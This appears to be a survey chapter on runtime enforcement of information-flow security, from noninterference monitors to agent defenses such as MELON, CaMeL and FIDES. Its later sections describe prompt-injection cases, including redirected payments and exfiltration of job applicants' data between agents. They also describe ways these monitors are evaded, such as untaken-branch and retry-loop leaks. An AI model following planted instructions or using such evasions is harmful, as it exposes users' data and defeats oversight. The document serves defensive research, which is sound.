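Comparing runs is also difficult at run time because the theorem covers all pairs of runs and a mechanism can try only a few. For example, a program might output 1 if a secret six-digit code is 424242 and 0 otherwise. A mechanism might run a second copy with the code 000000 and halt both if their outputs differ. For any code other than 424242, the outputs agree and the program outputs 0. If the code is 424242, the outputs differ and the mechanism halts the program, so an outsider who sees no output learns the code.

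### Monitoring the runs that happen anyway

A mechanism could also avoid starting extra copies and compare the runs that users cause in the ordinary course of events. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, developed monitors of this kind for policies written in HyperLTL, the temporal logic that Clarkson and colleagues designed. One of their formulas is a version of observational determinism:

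∀π. ∀π′. (O_π = O_π′) W (I_π ≠ I_π′)

π and π′ are runs, and I and O are the inputs and outputs that an outsider may see. W is "weak until", which requires its left side to hold until its right side does, or forever if the right side never holds. Any two runs must therefore have the same outputs for as long as their inputs agree.

What a monitor can conclude depends on how it receives the runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

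- *Parallel.* The monitor receives a fixed number of runs together. It can follow them step by step as they happen, or read complete recordings afterwards. Given two runs of program C with different secrets, it detects the leak at the first output.
- *Unbounded sequential.* Runs arrive one after another and may never stop arriving. The monitor compares each new run with the earlier ones, so it detects the leak in C once it has received runs with both secrets. It can never confirm that a program is secure, because the next run might violate the policy.
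- *Bounded sequential.* Runs arrive one after another up to a known limit. After the last run, the monitor can give a final verdict on the runs it has collected.

Formulas that require another run to exist are much harder to monitor. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of noninference, which requires that for every run there is another with the same public outputs but a dummy value in place of the secret. In a messaging app, the secret might be the user's address book and the dummy an empty one.

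As with generalized noninterference, the monitor can't report a violation when a matching run is missing, because that run may still arrive. If every run so far has a match, it can't report success either, because the next run may lack one. Finkbeiner and colleagues state that most policies that mix "for all" and "there exists" cannot be monitored when runs arrive one at a time with no limit on their number. If the number of runs is limited, the monitor can reach a verdict, but only about the runs it has collected.

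Storage is also a problem, because a simple monitor keeps every run to compare with each new one. If a policy requires all runs to show the same output, the monitor needs to keep only the first. If the output may depend on a public input, the monitor must store one output for each input that has occurred. Finkbeiner and colleagues give an algorithm that discards a run when another stored run already places the same or stricter requirements on future runs.

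Even with unlimited storage, the monitor can detect a leak only if the secret differs between runs. If the user's diary never changes, every session has the same secret, so the monitor has no pair of runs that could reveal a leak.

### Secure multi-execution

Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), proposed a mechanism that creates its own comparison run and never needs to compare the results. With two levels, high and low, it works as follows:

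1. The mechanism starts two copies of the program, a low copy and a high copy.
2. When the low copy reads a low input, it receives the real value. When it reads a high input, it receives a fixed dummy value, such as a blank diary.
3. When the high copy reads a high input, it receives the real value. When it reads a low input, it waits until the low copy has read that input and then reuses the value.
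4. Low outputs take effect only when the low copy produces them, and high outputs only when the high copy does. Each copy skips its other outputs and carries on.

With more levels, each level has its own copy, which receives real inputs only from that level and those below it.

The following table shows the result for the three one-bit programs when the real secret is 1 and the dummy is 0.

| Program | Low copy, given 0 | High copy, given 1 | What an outsider sees |
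|---|---|---|---|
| A: always output 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: always output 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: output the secret | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B behave as before, while C now behaves like A. No execution monitor can do this, because B and C share the run (1, 1). Secure multi-execution can distinguish them because it also has each program's output for the dummy secret.

Devriese and Piessens illustrate the mechanism with a script in a web-based email client that copies the text of the user's message into the address of an image on another server. Loading the image sends the message to the server's owner. The email text is a high input and the image request is a low output. Under secure multi-execution, the low copy makes the request with a dummy value in place of the text, and the mechanism skips the request from the high copy, which has the real text.

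The method is sound because high inputs cannot influence low outputs: only the low copy can produce low outputs, and it never receives high inputs. The timing of the outputs is safe too, as long as the low copy never waits for the high copy. Devriese and Piessens prove that if the low copy always runs first, two executions with the same low inputs will have produced the same low outputs after any number of steps. This guarantee covers the earlier program that leaks a secret number through the time it takes to count down to zero, because the low copy counts down from the dummy number.

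A single run cannot obey or violate noninterference, so transparency here means that the mechanism leaves every secure program unchanged. The literature on multi-execution often calls this *precision*. Devriese and Piessens prove it for terminating runs of programs that satisfy a termination-sensitive form of noninterference.

The high copy receives all the real inputs, so it produces the same high outputs as the original program. The low copy receives the real low inputs and dummy high ones. If the program is noninterferent, the dummy inputs don't affect its low outputs, so these also match those of the original program.

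The condition about termination matters for a program that outputs 1 and stops if the secret is 1, but loops forever if the secret is 0. This program satisfies only termination-insensitive noninterference. With a dummy secret of 0, the low copy always loops and never outputs 1, even when the original program would have.

The theorem also applies to each output channel separately, so it does not guarantee the order of outputs across channels. If the low copy finishes before the high copy starts, all the low outputs come first, even if the original program alternated between low and high outputs. *Secure Multi-Execution* (2013), by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, uses a schedule that preserves the original order.

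Requesting an input can itself affect the outside world. If a program asks the user "Are you sure?", running two copies could make the user answer twice. The rule that the high copy waits for the low copy's value and reuses it prevents this. Devriese and Piessens apply the same rule to any operation that acts on the outside world and returns a result. They rely on the copies making matching requests, which they prove for terminating runs of noninterferent programs.

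Running the copies one after another roughly multiplies the running time by the number of levels. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory. Devriese and Piessens implemented both schedules in Mozilla's JavaScript engine and tested them on seven programs from a Google benchmark suite and one of their own that mostly reads and writes. Some programs ran faster than a single copy would have, because one copy could work while another waited for input.

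*Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) transforms the program before it runs so that the program itself performs the multiple executions. The mechanism is then a rewriter and does not have to be part of the system that runs the program.

### What can a mechanism enforce without reading the program?

In *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (2015), Ngo, Massacci and colleagues asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it may run extra copies of a program but may not inspect its code. The programs they considered are deterministic and answer every input with an output in finite time. The mechanism can change outputs, but it must answer each input before it receives the next, so unlike an edit automaton, it can't withhold events indefinitely.

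They prove that such a mechanism can enforce only hypersafety policies, which are those where every violation can be demonstrated by a finite set of finite runs. Suppose a mechanism is sound and transparent for a policy that program X violates. The mechanism must then change X's answer to some finite input. By that point it has observed only finitely many finite runs of X, including the one it changes. It would also change the answer of any other program that produces all the same runs. Since a transparent mechanism never changes a program that obeys the policy, any such program must also violate the policy, so these runs are enough to prove a violation.

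Ngo and colleagues show that every hypersafety policy that meets two conditions has an enforcement mechanism. At least one program must satisfy the policy, and an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given finite set of runs already rules out compliance. Noninterference meets both conditions. Exactly which policies can be enforced this way remains open, because they did not prove that the second condition is always necessary.

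The mechanism must determine which extra runs to try. The policy "No Send after FileRead" requires no extra runs. For noninterference, infinitely many other runs could conflict with the current one, but Ngo and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the current run with a reference run that receives only the low inputs. If two runs with the same low inputs give different low outputs, at least one of them must also differ from the reference run. When the current run differs in this way, the mechanism can replace its low output with the reference run's.

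A fixed reference also keeps the corrections consistent. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that requires opposite inputs to produce opposite outputs. If a program always outputs 0, a mechanism that changes the output whenever both inputs would produce the same one will change it to 1 on both inputs. The program then always outputs 1, which still violates the policy. The solution is to leave the output for input 0 alone and correct only the output for input 1.

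The mechanism can also allow intended leaks. In one version, a function removes the confidential part of the inputs and keeps whatever the policy allows the program to reveal. The low copy could then receive the answer about Friday but nothing else from the diary.

For other policies, the general construction may be too slow to use, because it can test the program on every input sequence that comes earlier in some enumeration. The policy that a program must never reveal all k shares of a key is enforceable in principle, but Ngo and colleagues found no efficient set of test runs for it.

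### Using partial knowledge of the system

A policy that requires another run to exist is generally not hypersafety, so testing a black box is not enough to enforce it. A mechanism that has information about the system may be able to enforce it. *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties* (Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues, 2025) studies mechanisms that have a model of part of the target's behavior.

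They use "black-box" more strictly than Ngo and colleagues do, to mean an enforcer that has no information about the system and cannot run extra copies of it. Such an enforcer can enforce noninterference by setting every public output to 0, but this also changes the outputs of secure programs. So both papers can be right when one reports a transparent black-box mechanism for noninterference and the other reports that there is none.

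The main example is a login page that loads an advertisement from another site. The advertisement might change the address that receives the user's password. The page's owner has no list of trusted addresses, so the policy requires that every address used in a run with the advertisement also occur in some run without it. A mechanism that blocks every change by the advertisement would also block a harmless change that sets the correct address.

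Hsu and colleagues build the enforcer before the page is used. A tool explores the program and produces a finite model of its states and transitions. The user adds the interventions the enforcer may make, such as skipping an assignment. A solver then looks for the lowest-penalty set of transitions to remove so that the remaining behavior satisfies the policy and the program never gets stuck. At run time, the enforcer follows the program through the reduced model. If the advertisement tries to set an address for which the reduced model has no transition, the enforcer skips the assignment and the page continues.

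They built enforcers for ten JavaScript programs of at most 72 lines, and tested two of them with two policies each. The policies included noninterference, partial release of a secret, and several that require another run to exist. The solver took between a few seconds and five minutes for most enforcers, and almost nine minutes for the slowest.

The reported overhead, which is the extra time as a share of the running time with the enforcer, ranges from 3.5 to 28.64 per cent. As a share of the original running time, the largest overhead is about 40 per cent. Hsu and colleagues expect secure multi-execution to have a higher overhead, but they did not measure the difference because they could not get existing implementations to work.

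The guarantee holds only for systems that match the model. The tool that explored the JavaScript programs only approximates their behavior, so a run outside the model may break the policy. Finding the enforcer also takes an enormous amount of computation for large systems with loops, so the results on these small programs are little evidence of how the method would scale.

### Running an agent twice

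Language-model agents break several assumptions behind these mechanisms. A model usually samples its words at random, so two runs with the same diary may produce different emails. A mechanism that compares runs would then report leaks where there are none. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word, removes most of this variation. At higher temperatures, the mechanism would have to compare how often each output occurs, which takes many runs.

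Secure multi-execution handles randomness better because it never compares outputs. If the low copy never receives the diary and makes its random choices independently, its emails cannot depend on the diary. Transparency is harder to preserve because the copies may choose differently even when the agent is secure. For example, the low copy might offer a stranger a meeting at two o'clock while the high copy tells the user that it offered three.

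Tools cause a similar problem. A web search sends a query and returns a result, so under Devriese and Piessens's rule the low copy performs the search and the high copy reuses the result. Suppose the diary records that a meeting has moved to York. The low copy, with a blank diary, searches for trains to Leeds. The high copy needs the York timetable but receives the Leeds one. If the low copy makes no search, the high copy waits for a result that never arrives. The high copy could get the right timetable by searching for itself, but its query would reveal the diary entry to the search engine.

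Each copy also needs its own model calls, which are usually the main cost of running an agent. A system with five levels of secrecy would cost about five times as much to run.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, use a second run for a different purpose, to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or file. They observe that when such an attack succeeds, the agent's next tool call depends mainly on the planted text and much less on the user's request. MELON therefore repeats each step with the request hidden:

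1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual.
2. The same model receives all the tool results so far, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. One such prompt is "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
3. MELON records any tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run, without carrying them out.
4. It compares the agent's proposed calls with all the recorded ones. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent before the call takes effect.

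The masked run only proposes calls, so it cannot send a second email or make a second payment. MELON keeps the recorded calls from earlier steps because an agent under attack may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's. It measures similarity with a model that turns each call into a vector, so it can match calls despite small differences in wording. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the contents.

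Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases against banking, Slack, travel and workspace agents. They set the temperature to zero and used four styles of attack, which the table averages. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out every step the attacker wanted.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, MELON | User's task completed under attack, no defense | User's task completed under attack, MELON |
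|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 69.08% | 58.78% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 46.50% | 36.29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 54.65% | 46.30% |

MELON stopped almost all the attacks, but it also lowered GPT-4o's task completion when there was no attack, from 80.41 to 68.04 per cent. Repeating the user's request in the prompt raised completion to 76.29 per cent. The masked run roughly doubled the cost of calling the model.

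In normal use with GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine tasks, about 9 per cent of the total. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that the alarms are justified because such requests are dangerous. But the agent would still refuse to work through a user's genuine to-do list on the web.

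Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models, 73 per cent aimed to influence what the agent said to the user, for example to recommend an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. Comparing the agent's text as well as its calls made detection worse. Under the strongest style of attack on GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 0.95 to 17.33 per cent, because the agent worded its replies differently in the two runs even when it made the same malicious call in both.

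The proof behind the word "provable" in the MELON paper's title covers a version of the defense that averages the results of many masked runs with different neutral prompts. Its error bound shrinks exponentially with the number of prompts, assuming that attacks score above the threshold on average and harmless calls below it. The bound also requires the masked runs to err independently, but an attacker's text that misleads the model under one neutral prompt may well mislead it under the others.

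MELON approximates an integrity policy under which text from outside sources should not determine what the agent does. Strict noninterference would compare runs with the same user request but different outside text, and require the same tool calls in both. Almost no useful agent could satisfy this, because an agent that pays a bill has to take the amount from the bill. MELON instead compares the original run with one that keeps the outside text but hides the user's request, and forbids any call that appears in both. The agent's calls may therefore depend on outside text as long as they also depend on the user's request.

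This weaker policy allows some attacks that strict noninterference would forbid. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill on which an attacker has replaced the account number. The bill contains no instruction, so in the masked run the model summarizes it and proposes no payment. In the real run the agent pays the attacker, and MELON doesn't intervene because the masked run has no matching call.

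## Can a monitor enforce noninterference by tracking labels within one run?

Running a program a second time shows what a secret changes, but it doubles the work. Since the 1970s, researchers have also built monitors that control information flow within a single run. These monitors label each piece of data with how secret its sources are and update the labels as the program computes. Several have soundness proofs, which seems to contradict the result that no test of single runs can separate secure programs from insecure ones.

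Label monitors are sound but not transparent. *Safety versus Secrecy* (Volpano 1999) concludes that safety properties can have monitors that are both sound and complete, but secrecy cannot. A complete monitor is roughly one that accepts everything the policy allows. Label monitors are not complete, so they halt some programs that leak nothing.

### What a label monitor observes

A label monitor also observes more than an outsider does. When the secret bit h is 0, programs A and C both output 0, so an outsider can't distinguish them. A label monitor receives each assignment, branch and output together with the expression involved. It can therefore halt C, which outputs the variable h, without halting A, which outputs the constant 0.

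These finer events still do not allow exact enforcement. Consider three programs that branch on h:

- `if h = 1 then output 0 else output 0`
- `if h = 1 then output 1 else output 1`
- `if h = 1 then output 0 else output 1`

Only the last program leaks, and each of its runs produces the same events as a run of one of the other two. A monitor that follows only the executed instructions must therefore either miss the leak or disturb a secure program, as with programs A, B and C. Label monitors disturb all three, because they block any public output inside a branch that depends on a secret.

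The rule they enforce is a safety property of the run and its labels, since every violation occurs at a particular output. Boudol (2009), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Property*, argues for defining secure information flow this way. He defines it as the absence of security errors, which occur when a program puts a value computed from confidential information in a public place. For a simple language, he shows that this property is strictly stronger than noninterference. For example, a program that outputs h − h commits a security error although its output is always 0.

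### Labels on a four-line program

The simplest monitor has two labels, L for low and H for high. The *join* of several labels is H if any of them is H, and L otherwise. The monitor stores one label for each variable and one for the current branch, and applies these rules:

- *Expressions.* The label of an expression is the join of the labels of its variables. Constants have label L.
- *Assignments.* After `x := e`, the label of x is the join of the label of e and the branch label.
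- *Branches.* Inside `if e`, the branch label is the join of its previous value and the label of e. It returns to its previous value when the branch ends.
- *Outputs.* The program may output e publicly only if the label of e and the branch label are both L.

Suppose l is a public input and h is a secret bit, and a program has these four lines:

1. `x := l + 1`
2. `y := x + h`
3. `if h = 1 then x := 0 else x := 1`
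4. `output x`

When h is 1, the labels change as follows:

| Instruction executed | Branch label | Label of x | Label of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x := l + 1` | L | L | L |
| `y := x + h` | L | L | H |
| `x := 0`, inside the branch on h | H | H | H |
| `output x` | L | H, so the monitor halts the program | H |

Line 2 copies secret information directly into y, an *explicit flow*. Line 3 contains an *implicit flow* because anyone who learns that the program assigned the constant 0 can infer that h is 1, even though the constant itself is not secret. The branch label accounts for this inference.

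If h were 0, the program would assign 1 to x, x would again have label H, and the monitor would halt the program at the same line. An outsider therefore sees no output either way. If the output came just before line 3, the monitor would allow it, because x would then depend only on l.

### How a branch not taken leaks

The rules work here because both branches assign to x. They fail on a program from Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, shown here with an output at the end:

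1. `public := 1; temp := 0`
2. `if secret = 1 then temp := 1`
3. `if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0`
4. `output public`

| After line | When the secret is 1 | When the secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | public is 1 (L), temp is 0 (L) | public is 1 (L), temp is 0 (L) |
| 2 | temp is 1 (H) | temp is still 0 (L) |
| 3 | public is still 1 (L) | public is 0 (L) |
| 4 | the program outputs 1 | the program outputs 0 |

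The output equals the secret, yet the monitor detects no violation in either run. When the secret is 0, temp keeps its old value because of the secret, but its label stays the same because the monitor changes labels only on assignment. According to *From dynamic to static and back* (2009), problems like this led to a common view that monitoring is poorly suited to information flow. Researchers in the 1990s mostly analysed programs before running them instead.

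One remedy is to fix each variable's label in advance and forbid any assignment that would put secret information in a low variable. Russo and Sabelfeld had earlier proved that a monitor with fixed labels can be sound and accept more programs than a standard static analysis with fixed labels. But fixed labels rule out some harmless programs, such as one that overwrites a secret variable with 0 and then branches on it. A *flow-sensitive* monitor accepts such programs by letting a variable's label change during the run, but this also makes the leak through temp possible.

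*Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) closes the leak with a check on assignments, now known as the *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule. If the program tries to assign to an L variable inside an H branch, the monitor halts it. In the example, this happens at line 2 when the secret is 1. When the secret is 0, the program runs to the end and outputs 0. The outsider sees either 0 or nothing, which termination-insensitive noninterference permits.

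The rule also halts secure programs. Suppose a program sets temp to 0, changes it to 1 if the secret is 1, and then outputs the constant 5 without using temp again. It leaks nothing, but the monitor halts it whenever the secret is 1. An outsider who notices the missing 5 learns that the secret is 1, so the monitor has created a leak.

In *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009), Austin and Flanagan relax the rule. Their *permissive-upgrade* monitor allows the assignment but marks the variable as partially leaked, meaning that its label might have been L in another run. The monitor halts the program only if the program later branches on the marked variable. The program that outputs 5 can finish, while the program that leaks through temp still halts at line 3 when the secret is 1.

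### What soundness costs a purely dynamic monitor

Russo and Sabelfeld proved that every monitor of this kind has a similar limitation. They call a monitor purely dynamic if its decision about an instruction cannot depend on later instructions or on the contents of a branch the program did not take.

They compare such monitors with a static analysis by Hunt and Sands, which assigns labels line by line before the program runs. After a branch on a secret, this analysis gives label H to every variable that either side of the branch may change. By the theorem, no purely dynamic monitor can be sound and also leave unchanged every program that the analysis accepts.

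The proof uses three programs in which b and l start at 0 with label L:

| Program | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | `if h = 1 then b := 1` | `if b ≠ 1 then l := 1` | `output l` |
| c₁ | `if h = 1 then b := 1` | `if b ≠ 1 then skip` | `output l` |
| c₂ | `if h = 1 then skip` | `if b ≠ 1 then l := 1` | `output l` |

The instruction `skip` does nothing. The static analysis accepts c₁, which always outputs 0, and c₂, which always outputs 1. Suppose a purely dynamic monitor leaves both unchanged.

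- When h is 1, program c does not reach the assignment `l := 1`. It differs from c₁ only in that untaken branch, so the monitor must treat it like c₁ and let it output 0.
- When h is 0, program c does not reach `b := 1`. It differs from c₂ only in that untaken branch, so the monitor must let it output 1.

Program c therefore reveals h, and the monitor is not sound.

The theorem does not show that static analysis is better overall. The static analysis rejects the program `if l = 1 then output h else output 1`, where l is public, because of a branch that may never run, while a monitor allows every run in which l is not 1. Russo and Sabelfeld left open how many practical programs each approach treats more permissively.

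### What the program text adds

A monitor can avoid this trade-off if it may read the branch the program does not take. Russo and Sabelfeld describe such a *hybrid* monitor. When a program branches on a secret, the monitor lists the variables the other branch would have changed and raises their labels to H when the taken branch ends.

In the leaking program, temp then has label H after line 2 whether or not the assignment ran. Line 3 therefore branches on secret data, so public has label H after it in both runs. The monitor blocks the output whatever the secret is.

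Russo and Sabelfeld prove that this monitor is sound in the termination-insensitive sense and accepts every program that the static analysis accepts. It also accepts some runs of programs that the analysis rejects. It is not, however, transparent for noninterference, because it blocks a program that sets l to 1 if h = h and to 0 otherwise, and then outputs l. The output is always 1, but the rules only record that the branch condition mentions h.

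Instead of halting the program, the hybrid monitor can suppress a forbidden output or replace it with a default value. Replacement is unsafe inside a branch that depends on a secret, because the presence of an output can leak information. For example, if the program outputs something only when the secret is 1, even a default value reveals that the secret is 1. The monitor can suppress forbidden outputs inside such branches and replace them elsewhere.

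The hybrid monitor reads program text, so it is not an execution monitor in Schneider's sense. A purely dynamic label monitor can be one if assignments and branches count as events.

### CaMeL turns the agent's plan into a program

A monitor on a language model's tool calls has no assignments or branches to track. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the model processes its context as one stream of tokens, which may combine information from many sources. To be safe, the monitor has to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in the model's context. Two designs from 2025 avoid this by keeping some of the data away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

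In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, the model writes a program before it receives any outside data. CaMeL builds on Willison's *dual-LLM pattern* and has three main parts:

- A *privileged model* receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
- An *interpreter* runs the plan, makes the tool calls and stores their results in variables.
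- A *quarantined model* extracts or summarizes text when the plan asks for it. It has no tools, and its answers go into variables that the privileged model does not read.

For the request "email me the times of trains to Leeds", the plan might be:

1. `page = search_web("trains to Leeds")`
2. `times = ask_quarantined("List the departure times", page)`
3. `send_email("user", times)`

Suppose a stranger has planted an instruction on the web page to send them the user's diary. The privileged model has already written the plan, and no step in it opens the diary. The instruction may cause the quarantined model to return false train times, but it cannot add a tool call to the plan.

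Separating the models does not protect the arguments of the planned calls. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can redirect the report. CaMeL therefore also labels the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes each label as listing the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their labels. A policy for `send_email` could deny the call if the recipient is not a permitted reader of the report.

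*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of the guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent can follow only the paths in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data may decide which path the agent takes, but it cannot add one. The second part is that every tool call obeys the administrator's policies, so it is only as strong as those policies.

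The guarantee also assumes that the text CaMeL treats as the user's request comes from the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. In their test, one agent read job applications from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarized, and a third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database entered the summary, and the third agent's privileged model read it as part of its own request. The agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran this test without tool-call policies, so it shows only a failure of control-flow integrity. Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels.

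### Where CaMeL's labels leak

CaMeL runs its plans under a flow-sensitive label monitor, so it also has the problem of the branch not taken. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) demonstrates this with an account balance. CaMeL correctly blocks a plan that sends an email inside a branch on the balance. But it raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so an attacker's code can set a variable in one branch and test it in another, as in the example with temp. If the balance is above a threshold, the program skips the assignment that would have raised the label of a variable called `rich`. The label stays public even though the variable's value now reveals that the balance is above the threshold, so CaMeL lets the email go out.

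They also found a leak outside CaMeL's interpreter, which runs inside an ordinary Python loop that can retry after a failure. The labels do not cover this loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. One blocked attempt reveals at most one bit, which termination-insensitive noninterference permits, but an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

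CaMeL has no soundness theorem for its labels. According to Garby and colleagues, its designers called formalization crucial future work. Python makes formalization harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) mentions exceptions that redirect control flow and programs that inspect themselves, and recommends a small language built for security, with bounded loops and simple conditionals.

Garby and colleagues designed such a language, a form of lambda calculus in which every value carries a label. Programs in it cannot assign to ordinary variables. A program's changeable state is its conversation with the model, and the conversation has its own label. They proved a termination-insensitive form of probabilistic noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. The theorem has to be probabilistic because the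 model samples its answers.

A system can also check the plan's text before running it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has the agent write its code in Scala, whose compiler checks what each piece of code may do. For instance, code that processes classified data cannot print it, write files or use the network. Because this check happens before the run, it does not depend on which branch the program takes.

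### FIDES hides data from the planning model

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan for outside data it has not read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, in which the model instead chooses one call at a time, as in an ordinary agent. FIDES labels every message, tool call, argument and result.

Each label has two parts. The integrity part is *trusted* or *untrusted*, and data from several sources is untrusted if any source is. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. If Anna and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

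When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares its label with the label of the model's context. If adding the result would make the context less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name as an argument in later calls. For the same request about trains, a run might look like this:

| Call proposed by the model | What FIDES adds to the context | Integrity of the context |
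|---|---|---|
| `search_web("trains to Leeds")` | the name `#search_web_0` | trusted |
| `query_llm("List the departure times", #search_web_0)` | the name `#query_llm_0` | trusted |
| `send_email("user", #query_llm_0)` | a confirmation | trusted |

`query_llm` calls a quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES replaces each variable name with the stored text and its label just before a call runs. It can then apply a policy that requires the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allows untrusted text in the body of an email. A second policy can require that every recipient be permitted to read the message's contents.

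Sometimes the model's next call depends on the hidden data. For example, a user may ask the agent to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. The model can call `inspect` to bring the email into its context, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policy may block the calendar call.

FIDES can instead ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and reveal only the answer. The label records that the value is a single bit, and a policy may accept it because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. This is a deliberate exception to the labels, and an agent that asks many such questions can reveal many bits. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell, on a given run, whether such a value is the intended release or a real leak.

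The guarantee depends on correct labels and on knowing which data each tool may read or change. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and public. In their model, the attacker may alter outside data and observe the effects of some tool calls, but the model excludes timing and the length of network packets. In practice, some labels are guesses. For example, Costa and colleagues infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it.

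Under these assumptions, what they prove is *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that

for all d₁ and d₂: if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are possible contents of the data store and =_L means that their public parts are the same. The condition repeats the same calls with different secrets and compares the public results. It does not consider that a different secret might have led the agent to make different calls.

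The program `output h` violates explicit secrecy, but `if h = 1 then output 1 else output 0` satisfies it, because each path outputs a constant. Both programs reveal h. Similarly, if an agent calls a tool only when the diary shows that the user is away, anyone who observes a call learns that the user is away. Costa and colleagues note that explicit secrecy resembles Volpano's weak secrecy condition. Russo and Sabelfeld point out that Volpano's monitor checks only explicit flows and so does not enforce noninterference.

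Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because they consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. In their view, enforcing it would essentially mean blocking every tool that may write public data once the agent has called any tool that may read secret data. For the agent with three tools, one of the resulting rules would be "No Send after FileRead".

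## Why does the order of tool calls stand in for information flow?

A gateway between an agent and its tools receives the name, arguments and result of every call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) models a run as a sequence of these records and defines the agent's *context* at a given step as everything that came before it, including the model's own reasoning. When the agent proposes an email, the gateway can read the text but cannot determine which part of the context the model drew on, because finding out would require another run with a different context.

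### One label for the whole context

The cautious choice is to assume that everything in the context influenced whatever the model writes next. Costa and colleagues do this in their basic planner, the simpler design that FIDES improves on. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels of all its messages, and gives that label to the model's response. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in its monitor, FORGE, which records every message from the model as dependent on all the messages in the history the model received. FORGE may block a harmless call if some of these dependencies are not real, but it could allow a forbidden call if it missed a real one.

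Let ℓⱼ be the label of the result of call j, and suppose the user's request is public. Before call i, the label of the context is

cᵢ = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓᵢ₋₁,

where ⊔ is the join. A new result can raise this label but never lower it. The gateway lets call i send information to a recipient with label r only if

cᵢ ⊑ r,

which means that data labeled cᵢ may flow to someone with label r.

Now suppose there are only two labels, L and H, and the recipient is an outsider, whose label is L. The check passes only if cᵢ is L, which is the case exactly when no earlier call has returned secret data. The check on labels is therefore equivalent to a rule about order:

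□(send → ¬◆read).

Here `send` is any event that passes information to an outsider, and `read` is any event that returns secret data. No event in this example is both. The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) includes the same two operators, called "always" and "once", in a logic for monitors inside an operating system's kernel.

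The gateway only has to record whether a secret read has occurred, so it no longer needs to label anything. This takes one bit, as in the two-state automaton for "No Send after FileRead", and a halting monitor can therefore enforce the rule.

The derivation also works for richer labels. Suppose each document's label is the set of people who may read it. The agent may then email a person only if that person may read every document the agent has read so far. This gives one order rule per person. For example, the agent may not email Carla after reading a document that she may not read. To enforce all these rules, the gateway only has to store the set of people who may read everything the agent has read so far.

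### The high-water mark

An early version of this idea appears in Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969). ADEPT-50 let users with different security clearances share one IBM computer, and its designers had to decide how to classify new files automatically. According to Weissman, operators feared that automatic classification would overclassify files, while security officers feared that it would underclassify them.

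The designers assumed that most new files are made from existing ones. For each user's session, called a job, ADEPT-50 kept a record A of the highest classification among the files the job had opened. It started at the lowest level, and each time the job opened a file, the system updated it:

A(e) = max(A(e − 1), classification of the file opened at event e).

The system also kept the union of the files' special compartments, such as "CRYPTO". Weissman called this record the *high-water mark*, after the ring left in a bathtub at the water's highest level. A new file received the current mark. When the job closed the file, the system updated the file's classification if the mark had risen since the job opened it.

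This scheme did not track which data a program copied from one file to another, just as a gateway cannot track data inside a language model. Weissman reports that the scheme "rarely underclassifies, and tends to overclassify" files that a job creates after opening many others.

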